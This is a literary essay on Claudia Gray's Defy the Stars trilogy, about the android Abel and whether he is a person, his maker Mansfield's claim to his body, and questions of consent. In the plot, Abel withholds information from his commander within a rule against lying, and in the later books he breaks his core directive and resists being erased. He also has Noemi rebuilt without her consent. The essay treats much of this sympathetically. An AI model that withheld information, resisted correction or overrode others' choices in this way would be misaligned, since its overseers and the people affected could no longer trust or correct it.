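# Claudia Gray's Defy the Stars trilogy and its treatment of machine personhood

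## What are the Defy the Stars books, and what happens in them?

*Defy the Stars*, *Defy the Worlds* and *Defy the Fates* are young adult space novels by Claudia Gray. A war between Earth and its former colony, the planet Genesis, brings together Noemi Vidal, a seventeen-year-old Genesis soldier, and her enemy Abel, a "mech" from Earth, which is the books' word for a robot in human form.

Claudia Gray is the pen name of Amy Vincent, an American lawyer born in 1970. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Gray, Claudia* entry, she has written several paranormal and science fiction series for teenagers, including Evernight and Firebird. She started out writing fan fiction and has also written Star Wars novels.

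Little, Brown Books for Young Readers, an imprint of Hachette Book Group, published the first novel on 4 April 2017, the second on 3 April 2018 and the third on 2 April 2019. Each is about 500 pages long. Some readers know the trilogy as the Constellation series.

### The idea

Gray got the idea for the trilogy from *Prometheus*, a film she did not think was good. She told The Mary Sue, a pop culture website, that she went to see it about four times because she sensed something in it "trying to get out". She was drawn to Michael Fassbender's performance as the android David 8 and to the way the heroine, Elizabeth Shaw, behaves towards him. The other humans on the ship see David as just a machine, but he and Shaw seem to be sizing each other up, though Gray granted that this was more in the acting than in the script. She wanted a story that *Prometheus* did not tell, about a woman on some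 other, very important mission who also has to judge whether her companion is a person.

She gave much the same account in 2015 to Sam Wildman of the fan site Nerdophiles, adding that the question would not have "a really solid answer". The finished novels keep the first half of this design. Noemi needs Abel for a military job and makes up her mind about him along the way; she is not a roboticist or a judge. But the uncertainty fades. By the third book Noemi has long since decided that Abel has a soul, and the open question is who else will admit it.

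Gray was planning two books when she spoke to Wildman, though she thought the setting had room for more. Some readers of the third book later wished she had stopped at two.

### Earth, Genesis and the Gates

The story takes place about three hundred years from now. Earth is nearly exhausted, and humans have settled a handful of other planets. Most are hard to live on, but Genesis is fertile and temperate. The settled planets form a chain called the Loop. Matthew Hope (2024), in *Defy the stars book review*, counts five of them in the first novel; by the third, Abel thinks of six known worlds. Besides Earth and Genesis, they are Kismet, a tropical resort for the rich where everyone else does badly paid work; Cray, a planet of scientists; Stronghold; and Haven.

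Ships travel between planetary systems through Gates. A Gate is a metal ring dozens of kilometres wide that holds open one end of a wormhole, so a ship that enters it emerges instantly in another part of the galaxy. Genesis has two Gates. Earth's fleets arrive through the one that leads to Earth. The other leads to Kismet, and Earth has placed thousands of magnetic mines on the far side to keep Genesis from stirring up unrest in the other colonies. Destroying the Gate to Earth would stop the invasions, and much of the plot depends on this possibility.

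The people of Genesis are religious and choose to live plainly. They belong to many faiths (Noemi is a member of the Second Catholic Church) and are governed by an Elder Council. They have sworn to limit industry and make nothing new while something old still works, so they fight with aging equipment. In the opening chapters, excerpted on BingeBooks' *Defy the Stars* page, Noemi's troop ship is one of the newest in the fleet but is nearly forty years old, with patched hull breaches and worn harnesses.

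The conflict is called the Liberty War. The novel describes a long lull in the war, although publicity for the books describes decades of fighting. The first round ended about thirty years before the story opens. Genesis believed it had won and shut its weapons factories, but Earth came back with better ships two years before the first chapter.

Earth and Genesis are at war over independence and land. Earth wants to resettle billions of people on Genesis, and its inhabitants expect the newcomers to ruin it as they ruined Earth. Earth uses mechs as weapons, but neither government went to war over the treatment of mechs, and a victory for either side would not by itself change anything for them.

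Gray described the conflict to Wildman as one with "a decent argument on both sides". People on Genesis believe they are guarding one of the few unspoiled worlds, while people on Earth think that they paid for the colony and that the colonists are now leaving them to die. Noemi starts out with no patience for Earth's view, but she learns more about it on her travels. The Kirkus review of *Defy the Stars* sums up the difficulty well, noting that Earth's decay makes new homes necessary, yet nobody can trust Earth's leaders not to wreck those too. The balance tips further against Earth in the second book, when it attacks Genesis with a disease. After that, Gray keeps some balance mostly by showing the rulers of Genesis behaving badly too.

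### The mechs

Burton Mansfield, a cyberneticist on Earth, designed every mech in use. His company mass-produces twenty-five models, named alphabetically from Baker to Zebra. All but two look fully human, and every one is stronger than any human. Each model is designed for particular work. Charlies and Queens are the male and female soldiers, the Tare is the main medical model, and others do manual labour. All mechs of one model share the same face, so Noemi has seen the Charlie face dozens of times, and Genesis teaches its people to recognise all twenty-five models on sight.

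Mansfield gave each model only as much intelligence as its work requires. Darius Akide, a Genesis elder who once studied under Mansfield, tells Noemi's training class that the mech fighters are clever but lack the higher intelligence that might give them something like a conscience. Earth also had laws against developing mech minds too far, at least when Genesis last heard. The fighters travel to battle by the dozen or the hundred in bare, boxy ships with little life support, then fly out in armoured suits. Noemi thinks Earth is cowardly to kill people while risking none of its own.

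Abel is the A model, a prototype that Mansfield never mass-produced. He has the skills of the whole line and is quite vain about them. Two parts of his programming drive the plot. Directive One makes him protect and obey Mansfield above everything else. He must also obey his current commander, with a few exceptions, and he cannot lie to that person. He can leave things out, but only until the commander asks about them directly.

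### The plot

*Defy the Stars* opens with a rehearsal for the Masada Run, a suicide mission named after the fortress where, in the ancient account, Jewish rebels killed themselves rather than surrender to Rome. Seventy-five volunteers, including Noemi, are to blow up their ships against the Gate, which might disable it for two or three years or for only a few weeks. Earth's mechs interrupt the rehearsal, and one of them fatally injures Noemi's only friend, Esther Gatson. Noemi seeks help on a derelict research ship, the *Daedalus*, where Abel has been alone for almost thirty years. He tries to kill her, then finds that his programming makes her his commander. Esther refuses an artificial liver that could save her, because it would make her part machine, and she dies. In the chapters that the science magazine Nautilus reprinted, Noemi marches Abel to an air lock to throw him into space, decides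 that would be pointless, and then learns from him that a Gate has a weakness. Magnetic fields keep the gases inside it barely above absolute zero. Everyone has tried to weaken those fields, but a device that strengthened them would warm the gases and collapse the Gate for good. No human could survive the heat long enough to fly the device in, and ordinary mechs lose their higher functions when a task is destroying them. Abel could do it, but it would destroy him. The two travel the Loop to find the device, and on the way Noemi comes to think of him as a person. In the end she refuses to sacrifice him, so the Gate stands. Noemi goes home, and Abel leaves as captain of his own ship, fleeing Mansfield, who wants to put his own mind in Abel's body.

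In *Defy the Worlds*, Noemi is back on Genesis, where, according to Kirkus Reviews (2018), she is ostracized for not letting Abel die to destroy the Gate. Hundreds of star-shaped probes come through the Gate and infect the planet with a plague called Cobweb, so severe that the authorities send Noemi to Earth to surrender. Mansfield captures her on the way and uses her as bait for Abel, who comes after her knowing what Mansfield wants. The chase takes them to Haven and to Mansfield's daughter, Gillian Shearer, who intends to carry out the transfer of her father's mind. Abel helps save Genesis from the plague, but the Elder Council still rules that he is a soulless automaton who may not stay. When Earth attacks again, Genesis has allies among the Vagabonds, who live aboard their own ships. Abel wins the Battle of Genesis by linking himself to his ship and reprogramming Earth's mechs to attack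 one another. Meanwhile, Akide has decided to sacrifice Abel to destroy the Gate. He tries to kill Abel and shoots Noemi, and Abel kills him. The book ends with Noemi close to death and frozen in a cryosleep pod.

*Defy the Fates* begins minutes later. Noemi's nerves are too badly damaged for ordinary medicine, so Abel sets out for Haven to bargain with Gillian Shearer for the technology that could rebuild her. He is prepared to give up his body in exchange. His friend Virginia Redbird, a scientist from Cray, asks whether Noemi would want that, given what Genesis teaches about mechs, but he dismisses the question. Noemi wakes as the first hybrid of human and mech, a condition Esther had died to avoid. She is frightened and angry, and asks for time. Genesis later exiles her. The rest of this summary comes from readers' accounts on Goodreads. Mansfield returns in Abel's body, but Abel defeats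 him from within and denies him another life. Noemi tells the Vagabonds the truth about a Genesis plan that would have killed people on Earth, and many of them join her. Gillian surrenders, Earth loses control of the colonies, and Genesis agrees to take in settlers. When the Genesis council wants to try Abel for Akide's death, Noemi persuades it not to. The council offers her citizenship again, but she declines and leaves with Abel to explore.

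### Two points of view

The chapters alternate between Noemi's and Abel's viewpoints, in the third person and the present tense, and each is limited to what that character perceives and thinks. In Abel's first chapter, the second in the trilogy, he is floating in the dark, replaying *Casablanca* from memory and hoping that someone will come. Noemi has not yet met him, so the reader knows a good deal about Abel that she has to work out from his behaviour. The viewpoint can also change in the middle of a crisis, as when Esther dies in one of Noemi's chapters and the walk to the air lock directly afterwards is told from Abel's viewpoint. Gray told Wildman that she especially enjoyed being in Abel's head and seeing the world in a way that is "not totally human".

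### Reception

The first book was the best received. Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly both gave it starred reviews, which mark books they particularly recommend, and Publishers Weekly called it "poignant and profound". It was also nominated for a Dragon Award for young adult fiction. Reviews of the second book were favorable but less enthusiastic. Kirkus Reviews found it "a fast, fun follow-up", and School Library Journal recommended it to anyone who had liked the first.

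Reviewers were more divided on the third book. Forever Young Adult's reviewer found the ending satisfying but thought the book "the least compelling" of the series, with dangers that nearly repeated earlier ones in the same volume. Many Goodreads reviewers liked it, but many of them also found it repetitive because Abel and Noemi are separated again and each tries again to die for the other. Several thought the story should have ended with the second book. One wanted far more about Noemi's change into a hybrid, and another noticed that her new abilities hardly matter in the final conflict.

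## What persuades Noemi, and the reader, that Abel is a person?

Noemi has good reason to distrust a mech's human looks, so Abel's appearance alone won't persuade her that he is a person. In her first firefight, described in the BingeBooks sample, she glimpsed a man in his mid-twenties inside one of the attacking suits. He had skin and hair much like hers and could have been her dead brother, grown up. He was a Charlie, a model of mech, and her hesitation nearly got her killed. Genesis has taught her that mechs have no souls and are not alive, and when she catches herself treating Abel as someone, she puts it down to anthropomorphizing, a recruit's mistake.

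### The rules Abel obeys

Noemi gains command of Abel almost by accident, because, as Forever Young Adult explains, she is the only conscious human in the area. She keeps that authority until someone entitled to override her releases him. He could outrun her, outshoot her or kill her with one hand, but he cannot disobey her or defend himself against her.

The chapters in Nautilus show the limits of Noemi's authority over Abel. When Esther refuses the artificial liver, Noemi orders Abel to operate anyway. He refuses, explaining that a patient's wishes about the end of life outrank his commander's. Noemi thinks of this as mock morality, and she has a point, since Mansfield wrote the rule and Abel would follow it whether or not he cared about Esther. Abel then suggests, unasked, freezing Esther until doctors can clone her a new liver. This is a little harder to attribute to a rule, though a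 good medical program would also list the alternatives. The cryosleep pods need power from the ship's main grid, which Abel had shut down when he took Noemi for an intruder, and Esther dies just before he gets it running again.

Abel is forbidden to lie, but he can still withhold information. When Noemi asks why Mansfield would fly into a war zone, Abel says only that Mansfield was doing critical scientific research. She asks what he was researching, and Abel has to tell her that it was a weakness in the Gate. Two questions later she knows that a Gate can be destroyed. Abel had hoped she would not think to ask. So he prefers one outcome and works towards it within the rules, though the same could be said of a chess program.

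Noemi has only Abel's word that he cannot lie. When she tells him she doesn't completely trust him, he asks, almost irritably, why she is staking a mission on what he has told her. He points out that if he could lie about the risks, he could also lie about the benefits. She thinks this is a fair point and doesn't answer.

### The air lock

Esther's death leaves Noemi hating Abel more than she knew she could hate anything. She tells him that if he had not wasted time trying to kill her, they could have saved Esther. He thinks about it and says she is correct. Gray then switches to his point of view.

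Abel's programming covers many kinds of conflict between people, but not this one, and he is wary and even worried. Noemi asks where the nearest air lock is. It is the equipment bay where he has just spent thirty years, but he doesn't tell her this because he doubts she would be interested. When she tells him to walk there, he realizes at once that she means to throw him into space, where the cold would permanently damage his organic tissues after seven to ten minutes.

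Abel is not afraid to die, but he feels that dying this way is wrong and somehow unjust. He wonders if the feeling is a malfunction, or just pride, because it galls him that the most complex mech ever made should be thrown away. He tries to see it from Noemi's side. He comes from Earth, he nearly killed her half an hour ago, and she has no reason to trust his programming. Her decision begins to look almost logical, but that doesn't make him feel any better.

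Abel steps through the door without hesitating. Then he notices that he is running through seven ways to kill Noemi, none of which he can use, and asks himself why. He realizes that he wants to live, which he distinguishes from not wanting to die. He wants to see the colony worlds, spend at least a day on Earth, find out what happened to Mansfield, watch *Casablanca* properly again and ask more questions, even if nobody answers them. But he thinks that what a mech wants doesn't matter. He turns round to look at Noemi, because after so long alone it helps him to see a human face.

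Noemi raises her hand to the control panel but does nothing. After a while Abel asks whether she needs help understanding the controls, and she says she understands them. She tells him that she had wanted to hate him, but that she might as well hate a wheel, since he is not a person, has no soul, and has to obey his programming. He asks if he may come out now, and she moves aside.

Noemi spares Abel because she is sure he is a thing. She doesn't discover that he wants to live, and he doesn't tell her. Soon afterwards, when she is planning to have him destroy the Gate and himself with it, she recalls the scene as evidence that he has no instinct for self-preservation strong enough to override an order. She is right that he would obey, since he did walk in, but she missed everything that went on in him as he walked.

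### Free will and sin

At the air lock, Noemi reasons that Abel has no free will because he does what his programming makes him do. Without free will there can be no sin, so he did not sin in causing Esther's death, and hating him for it makes no sense.

That much follows if one accepts the first step, but Noemi's further claim that Abel is not a person and has no soul does not. Most Catholics would say that a newborn baby has a soul, though it cannot commit a sin. Noemi's argument is about whether Abel can do wrong, and it doesn't settle whether anyone can wrong *him*, which is what he was wondering about on the way to the air lock.

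Readers also know more than Noemi does about Abel's part in Esther's death. He had been flashing a torch at the window in a pattern of prime numbers, hoping to attract another mech. A mech then left the battle and headed for his ship, and Esther followed it. It punched through her ship's hull. Noemi's argument would still have cleared Abel if she had known this.

Gray later uses the same principle to nearly the opposite effect. In a line that readers collected on Goodreads, in *Defy the Stars Quotes*, the speaker repeats that there is no sin without free will and then adds, "I know you tried. Thank you for trying". The words fit the moment when Mansfield commands Abel to kill Noemi. The principle was a reason to treat Abel as equipment at the air lock, but here it is a way of forgiving him in advance, and thanking him for trying treats him as more than equipment. If Abel can try, something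 in him resists the programming.

The line "Your soul is bigger than your programming," from the same book, states that thought directly. At the air lock, Noemi contrasted having a soul with obeying a program. This line still distinguishes the two, but now Abel has both, and his soul is bigger.

The same principle also bears on Abel's innocence. One Goodreads reviewer quotes a passage in which Abel reflects that Noemi would not kill innocents to make her world safe, then decides that he cannot count as one because humans build mechs to be disposable. But if he is incapable of sin, as she told him, he is innocent. In another of the collected lines, a victory won by sacrificing an innocent is no victory. That fits her refusal to sacrifice him to destroy the Gate, a decision she could have reached from her own premises without settling whether he had free will.

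The best evidence that Abel has a will is that he disobeys. In *Defy the Fates* (Gray, 2019), he recalls believing that Directive One held complete power over him until the order to kill Noemi. He concludes that love is stronger than any programming. He may be right, but a machine can depart from its orders without having a will. The mech that left the battle did something Noemi had never seen a mech do, but only because its programming compelled it to investigate signals like Abel's. When Abel later does something else his programming should have prevented, he assumes there is an error he hasn't found yet. Gray never rules this out, but Noemi stops finding it the more likely explanation.

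Noemi isn't obviously free herself at the start. She has taken orders all her life from her foster parents, teachers, officers and church. Going after the Gate without asking the Elder Council is the first major decision she makes on her own authority, and she makes it a few minutes after telling Abel that he only does what he must.

### The evidence for an inner life

Abel's thirty years alone are more the cause of his other changes than a sign of feeling. With nothing new to take in, he goes back over his whole past until, in the BingeBooks sample, his mind is "forced to deepen". He suspects that the change is not for the better. A machine without feelings might also turn strange if it spent thirty years adjusting itself to the same stored records. He tried to tear open the door although he knew the odds to the hundredth decimal place, which sounds like desperation, but he had nothing to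 lose by trying and nothing else to do.

Abel's hope is more interesting. From outside, his signalling looks like that of a distress beacon, but he also reasons like someone who hopes. He cannot accept that Mansfield would have left him behind, so he keeps thinking of other explanations, including the unlikely one that Mansfield is asleep in a pod on the same ship. Directive One could produce some of this, because a machine built to protect Mansfield has to keep allowing for the chance that he is alive, but it is less clear why hoping would hurt such a machine.

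Abel's pride is the trait that everyone notices first. He tells Noemi that he is superior in most respects, and is pleased when the name of his designer, Mansfield, finally seems to impress her. She blames Mansfield, who she thinks was showing off with this one and for some reason gave it sarcasm. She could well be right, since boasting is easy to program and Abel's boasts are accurate. The pride he keeps to himself at the air lock is better evidence that he is a person. He notices it distorting his judgment and tries to correct for it, although a well-designed machine could also check itself for bias.

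Abel also dreams. *Our Worlds Belong To Us*, a review at Speculative Chic, compares his dreaming to that of Sonny, the unusual robot in the film *I, Robot*, and one Goodreads reviewer writes that Abel developed the ability while he was marooned. His dreams seem to belong to a private life, since they do nothing for whoever commands him, but Noemi would have no way to tell whether he had experienced anything. A machine could recombine its stored memories while dormant and describe the results afterwards.

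Abel's sense of injustice is the strongest evidence for the reader that he is a person, but the weakest for Noemi. A program that had learned how people use the word "unjust" could apply it to its own destruction, especially if saying so might save it. Abel only thinks that his destruction is unjust, and he still thinks so after arguing Noemi's side to himself. Because he doesn't say it aloud, he can't be trying to impress anyone, but Noemi also can't count it in his favour.

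The last piece of evidence is Abel's love for Noemi. He tells her that it may be only a close simulation of love, but that he feels it with all the strength he has. He listens for her voice and notices details about her that are of no use to him. She has even made him think in metaphors. But a machine without feelings could deliver the same speech, and Abel could have learned how such speeches go during his thirty years with *Casablanca*. If he cannot lie to Noemi, then he believes what he is telling her, but he could still be mistaken about himself.

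Elsewhere in the book, Abel corrects Noemi about his motives, saying he would die for her because he loves her, not because she is human. Mansfield could have programmed a mech to die for humans, and the death would look the same. The two cases differ only in motive, and Noemi has to take Abel's word for his.

So hardly anything on the list would convince a determined sceptic who could only watch Abel and listen to him. Noemi is convinced because the evidence accumulates and she lives with him for weeks. Speculative Chic's reviewer also points out that Abel's brain is part processor and part gray matter, which makes him closer to a cyborg than to a robot. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel could therefore accept Abel as a person and still reject every machine made of metal and silicon. But mechs in general contain a good deal of biological material, so the tissue alone can't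 explain why Abel is special.

### "It" and "he"

Noemi's pronoun for Abel changes before her opinion of him does. In her chapters he is "it" at first. While he is giving Esther a transfusion, Noemi studies "its—his face" and sees that he looks younger than other mechs, with a strong nose and a slightly lopsided smile. After that he is mostly "he". She makes the change without any argument, only after looking at him closely, something that nearly got her killed in her first battle.

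Noemi is therefore already thinking of Abel as "he" when she tells him that he is no more a person than a wheel is. The pronoun shows how she has begun to react to him, but her beliefs take much longer to change. Afterwards she still sometimes corrects herself, for example from "the mech" to "Abel". Kevin Brophy's review of the novel for the Australian site Reading Time uses "him/it".

### What the reader can see

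The reader doesn't suspect for long that Abel is only simulating feelings, because Gray reports them directly. The narrator of his chapters says that he wants to live, just as the narrator of Noemi's chapters says that she is grieving. Nothing in the writing suggests that "wants" is only shorthand for something mechanical in Abel's case. A reader could insist on that interpretation, but nobody would read Noemi's chapters that way.

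Showing readers Abel's thoughts is an effective way to persuade them that he is a person. A StoryGraph reviewer began the book doubting that anyone could really love a robot, but halfway through could see Abel as someone with a soul. On Goodreads, the blogger Mogsy found his development convincing and remarked that Gray puts the reader inside his head while it happens. But this method gives readers evidence that Noemi lacks. She has only his behaviour to go on, like Elizabeth Shaw in *Prometheus*, while readers already know what he feels and wait for her to notice. People judging a real AI system also have no narrator to tell them what it feels.

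The narration establishes that Abel has feelings, though he is as puzzled by them as anyone and keeps suspecting a fault. It leaves open whether he chooses freely or has a soul in Noemi's sense, because no report of his feelings could show either.

The narration also favours Abel over other machines. In the first book no Charlie or Queen gets a chapter, so readers see them only from outside, as Noemi does, and usually when they are shooting at her. Abel, too, says that mechs cannot care, in a line collected in *Defy the Worlds Quotes*. He adds that humans deserve to be called cold-blooded more than mechs do, because humans can care and often choose not to.

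### Love and the soul

Some readers dislike how much the case for Abel's personhood depends on romance. Elle, a Goodreads reviewer who loved the book, objected that Gray presents falling in love as a way for Abel to become more human, arguing that nobody needs to fall in love to have a soul. Arifel, a less enthusiastic reviewer on Worlds Without End, wrote drily of his "Capacity to Love" and noted that he and Noemi are conveniently heterosexual.

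Elle also offers the best defence, that Noemi changes her mind because she realizes Abel has a soul, not because she has fallen for him. The order of events supports this. Abel hopes, takes offence and wants to live before he has any reason to love Noemi, so a reader who skipped the romance would still have most of the evidence. Another Goodreads reviewer, nemo, denies that Abel becomes human. On this reading, humans are no better than mechs to begin with, and Abel becomes something distinct from both. The second book partly supports this, because Abel doesn't sound like he is trying to qualify as human. He notices how quickly people expect one another to move on, and wonders if human love is weaker than his.

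A narrower version of Elle's objection still holds, though. Abel tells Noemi that because of her he has been truly alive, and when he finally breaks Directive One, Gray credits love. In these books, a mech who wanted to live but had never loved anyone would find it much harder to persuade others that it was a person.

The word "soul" brings in Noemi's religion. In *Two Great Minds*, a joint review for Women Write About Comics, Wendy Xu and Angel Cruz thought this set the novel apart. Xu argued that most stories about AI avoid faith. *Westworld* explains its robots' consciousness scientifically, while *Blade Runner* and the manga *Chobits* go no further than philosophy. She admired Gray's humility in admitting that people might build a conscious being without being able to explain its consciousness. Cruz, who is religious, had not read another young adult novel that approached this idea in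 the same way.

Xu's claim is a bit too broad, since the remade *Battlestar Galactica* is full of machines that believe in God. Gray, however, gives the religious problem to a human. Noemi has to decide whether her faith has room for Abel, and she isn't sure she has much faith. She has learned that faith should eventually become more than rules and turn into a living spirit inside her, but although she goes to church and prays, this has never happened. Before she can believe it about herself, she comes to believe something similar about Abel, that there is more in him than the rules he runs on.

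A soul is a poor criterion for personhood because nobody can test for one. In one of the collected lines, the opposite of faith is certainty, not doubt. Noemi's belief in Abel is faith of this kind, and it lets her stop waiting for proof that his behaviour could never give her. But the members of the Elder Council share much of her religious upbringing and still rule against him.

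## Does Abel's maker own his body and mind?

The Elder Council turns Abel away because it thinks a mech has no soul. Burton Mansfield's claim on Abel rests on having designed and built him to become Mansfield's next body, so it doesn't depend on whether Abel has a soul.

Abel is a younger copy of his maker, Mansfield, who meant to move his own mind into Abel's body when he grew old. This procedure, called consciousness transfer, would erase Abel's mind. A reader on NetGalley, a site for reviews of advance copies, disliked the romance partly because Abel has an elderly man's genes.

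The early chapters contain clues to this, though neither Abel nor Noemi recognises them. In the Nautilus excerpt, Noemi watches Abel treat Esther and wonders why anyone would make a mech so specific and so advanced. His face is distinctive, unlike the bland, pleasant faces of other mechs, and Akide taught her that extra intelligence only gives a mech another way to break down. Abel's face and intelligence both make sense if he has to look like one particular man and have room for that man's mind.

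### The father

Abel remembers Mansfield fondly. In the BingeBooks sample, he recalls Mansfield explaining that humans need a flashlight to rewire a ship and adding, "Not like you, my boy." Abel smiled back, proud that he could serve better than a human. He could never despise humans for being weaker, because Mansfield was human.

Mansfield asked Abel to call him father, according to Speculative Chic. When Abel thinks of speaking to Mansfield again at the air lock, Gray puts "father" in quotation marks. She drops them a few pages later, when Noemi calls Mansfield a son of a bitch and Abel is indignant that she would insult his father.

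Once Abel learns the plan, he has a second explanation for all of this. Mansfield was admiring abilities he expected to have himself one day. Abel had been sure that only death would keep Mansfield from coming back for him, but Mansfield was alive, and if he still wanted Abel, he had a selfish reason. Mansfield may still have felt affection for Abel, as a farmer can be fond of an animal he means to slaughter, but that affection would do little to protect Abel.

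The NetGalley reviewer who wrote most about Mansfield thought readers would naturally suspect him, while Abel had no reason to. A Goodreads reviewer found the bond between father and son devastating even though Mansfield is absent for most of the book, and credited Abel for that. This is fitting, because readers have only Abel's side of the relationship while Mansfield is absent.

### Directive One

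Readers often use Gray's term "Directive One" for Abel's programmed loyalty, though Readers First's *Superb sequel*, a reader's review of the second book, uses "Direction One". Early in the first book, Gray calls it his "primary directive", which requires Abel to protect Mansfield, honor him, obey him above all others and preserve his life no matter what. In the third book, she states that this outranks Abel's own survival.

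Neither version mentions love. Mansfield may have programmed that separately, or it may have grown out of Abel's time with him.

Abel's directive to preserve Mansfield's life covers the transfer as well as guarding him from harm. If Mansfield is dying and Abel's body could save him, Abel has to hand it over. Gray confirms this in the third book, where she says the directive would require Abel to go to Haven and give himself up.

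Abel could not simply refuse when he discovered Mansfield's plan. He did not learn that he could disobey until Mansfield ordered him to kill Noemi. It is unclear whether he could have disobeyed for his own sake.

### From bait to bargain

In the second book, Mansfield uses Noemi as bait, now relying on Abel's attachment to her instead of Directive One. Mansfield didn't program this attachment, and it has already overridden his programming once.

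The second book also expands transfer from one old man's private plan into a promise of immortality for a few people. Mansfield's daughter, Gillian Shearer, has developed organic mech technology, which is not yet on sale when the third book opens. A Goodreads reviewer quotes a passage from that book in which someone tells Noemi that Gillian would certainly try to sell a product before perfecting it, to raise the money to perfect it. If transfer ever went on sale, the first customers would presumably be rich.

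An old man could transfer his mind into a mech without wronging or killing anyone if Gillian could make one with no mind of its own. But the mech would need a brain capable of holding a human mind, and Abel's history suggests that such a brain may develop its own. A mech better suited to the procedure is therefore more likely to be someone the procedure would kill.

By the third book, Mansfield's mind has no body and needs one. When Abel proposes going to Gillian to save Noemi, Virginia Redbird reminds him that Gillian wants to tear out his consciousness and give his body to Mansfield, her father. Abel replies, "That means I have something to bargain with."

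Virginia then asks whether Directive One is making him do this. It is a good question, since the directive would send him to the same planet to meet the same woman. Abel says it isn't, and his demand that Noemi be healed in return supports this, because Directive One would have him give himself up for nothing. He also talks of stealing the technology instead, though he privately thinks he has little chance of succeeding. Forever Young Adult describes him as looking for a way to double-cross Gillian.

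The offer also assumes that Abel's body is his to trade. If Mansfield owned it, Gillian would owe Abel nothing in exchange for it. Her willingness to bargain doesn't mean she accepts that Abel owns his body, because a deal may be easier than catching him.

Noemi helps Abel escape after the operation, so quickly that one Goodreads reviewer complained it was too easy. But Mansfield later takes over Abel's body. Noemi knows that the person with Abel's face isn't Abel. Abel's mind is still there, and he and Mansfield fight inside it, in what another reviewer called a "somewhat cheesy, but mostly awesome metaphysical journey". Abel wins and, although he still loves Mansfield, refuses to let him live on.

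The reviewer who describes that scene says Abel refuses because Mansfield doesn't deserve another life. If that is his reason, it's too weak, because it would give him no grounds to refuse a kind and generous man who wanted his body. Mansfield would have no right to Abel's body however good he was.

### "I made it, for this, so it is mine"

Mansfield implies that Abel belongs to him because he made Abel for this purpose. That argument could justify owning a chair, but it fails with children, whom parents also make. Some parents have children for a purpose, such as working on the farm or inheriting the business, but children who choose to do something else are not stealing from their parents.

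Once Abel can want to live, Mansfield has no claim to own him, however carefully he designed him. Mansfield could answer that he has a better claim than any parent, because parents don't design their children and he chose Abel's face, his skills and the rules he obeys. But those choices only show how much control he had before there was anyone to wrong. If designing someone strengthened a claim to own them, parents who picked their child's genes would own more of the child than parents who left them to chance.

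Mansfield also didn't make all of the mind he wants to erase. Thirty years alone on the *Daedalus* changed Abel in ways nobody planned. Even if making something meant owning it, Mansfield would have a claim only to Abel as he was when Mansfield left him there. I wouldn't put too much weight on this argument, since erasing Abel after a week would have been just as wrong if he already had a mind that could be wronged.

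Abel's maker might also say that Abel would not exist without the plan, and that a short life is better than none. But the same reasoning would allow a couple to have a child in order to harvest its organs.

Perhaps Mansfield owns only the body, and Abel's mind just happens to be in it. Their shared genes don't support Mansfield's claim, because identical twins also share genes and neither owns the other. Abel's mind also has nowhere else to go. If Gillian can preserve her father's mind without a body, she might be able to preserve Abel's too, but Virginia expects her to destroy it.

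One NetGalley reviewer quotes a line from the first book that Mansfield's greatest sin was "creating a soul and imprisoning it in a machine". I think this blames him for the wrong thing. Abel likes his body and is vain about what it can do. If anything imprisons Abel, it is Directive One, and the worst thing Mansfield plans is to kill him.

Earth makes a similar argument about Genesis. In Noemi's view, Earth colonized the planet only to resettle its own people there later, and now the inhabitants are in the way. Angel Cruz, in her joint review with Wendy Xu, thought Gray deliberately recalled colonial attitudes in the reasons for Abel's existence. The two cases differ, though, because a planet can take in newcomers without killing its inhabitants, as Genesis eventually agrees to do, while Abel would not survive Mansfield's plan.

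### Does programmed love count as consent?

Abel loves Mansfield and, at least at first, would die for him. If Abel died willingly, Mansfield could say that he was accepting a gift.

Abel's love for Mansfield may be real even though it was programmed. Human children don't choose to love their parents either. Evolution and upbringing produce most of that love, and nobody concludes that it is fake. Abel's love also survives everything he learns about Mansfield, including the theft of Abel's body.

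Consent requires the ability to refuse, and Mansfield wrote Directive One so that Abel couldn't. Any permission Abel gave under those conditions would be an answer Mansfield had determined himself. When Abel becomes able to refuse, he runs away. By the end he loves Mansfield and refuses him anyway, which shows that the love never amounted to consent.

In the second book, Abel comes to understand love as "a thing freely given". By that standard, what he gave Mansfield under Directive One was at least partly not love.

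Mansfield built Abel to value another person's life above his own, and after Abel breaks free, he repeatedly puts Noemi's life first. His devotion to her may be the same habit directed at a different person. One Goodreads reviewer headed a glowing review "Love is Directive One", a sweet title that also makes his love sound programmed. Another wrote that getting yourself nearly killed is romantic once, or maybe twice, and after that it's a way to manipulate somebody's feelings.

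Abel's readiness to die for someone isn't evidence that he is following a directive. Nobody programmed Noemi, and she volunteered for the Masada Run, a suicide mission, mainly to keep Esther alive. Abel's old loyalty to his maker was programmed, but he came to love Noemi without being ordered to.

### Noemi's new body

Abel decides to have Noemi rebuilt while she is in cryosleep and he can't ask her. Nobody has combined human and mech to this extent before. She lives in 217 of the 289 simulations he has run in his head. When Virginia asks whether he means to heal Noemi or repair her, he says both. He distinguishes this from consciousness transfer because Noemi would keep her own body and mind, though she would no longer be fully human.

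Abel has seen Esther refuse even a single artificial organ. "That isn't human life," she said of living with one. Her view was strict for Genesis but not bizarre. Doctors there rarely use artificial organs, and people regard unnatural ways of avoiding death as futile or even cowardly. Esther's parents spent weeks debating whether her father should have laser surgery on his eyes. Noemi thought Esther would have refused a cloned liver as well. Abel honoured Esther's decision because his programming gave him no choice.

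Abel has some reason to think that Noemi would choose differently. She ordered him to perform Esther's transplant against Esther's wishes. She also prayed for Esther to see that staying alive mattered more than anything, though she prayed silently and Abel couldn't hear it. Doctors routinely treat unconscious patients on weaker evidence than her order, provided they know of no refusal.

Abel himself makes a worse argument when he tells Virginia that Noemi won't mind becoming part mech because she was the first person to believe he has a soul. Virginia answers that people sometimes find it easier to accept a difference in someone else than in themselves. He finds this too illogical to discuss. He thinks Noemi will wake up "Stronger. Faster. Better", as a designer might describe a new model.

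Abel also has time, because the pod's cryosleep can keep a person alive indefinitely. He couldn't have woken Noemi safely to ask her, but he could have taken Virginia's doubts more seriously. He already knew that Noemi had refused to let him die for her entire planet, so she was unlikely to want a bargain in which he died for her. Virginia tells him so, and he says that Noemi would understand.

Like Mansfield, Abel makes a permanent decision about another person's body and feels sure that he is entitled to. I don't think it is the same wrong in a milder form, though. Mansfield treats Abel as property, while Abel acts like a frightened relative in a hospital who is too certain of what the patient would want. He gains nothing from the operation except Noemi's survival, and he expects to die as a result. She also wakes up able to tell him that he was wrong, whereas Abel would not have survived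 Mansfield's plan.

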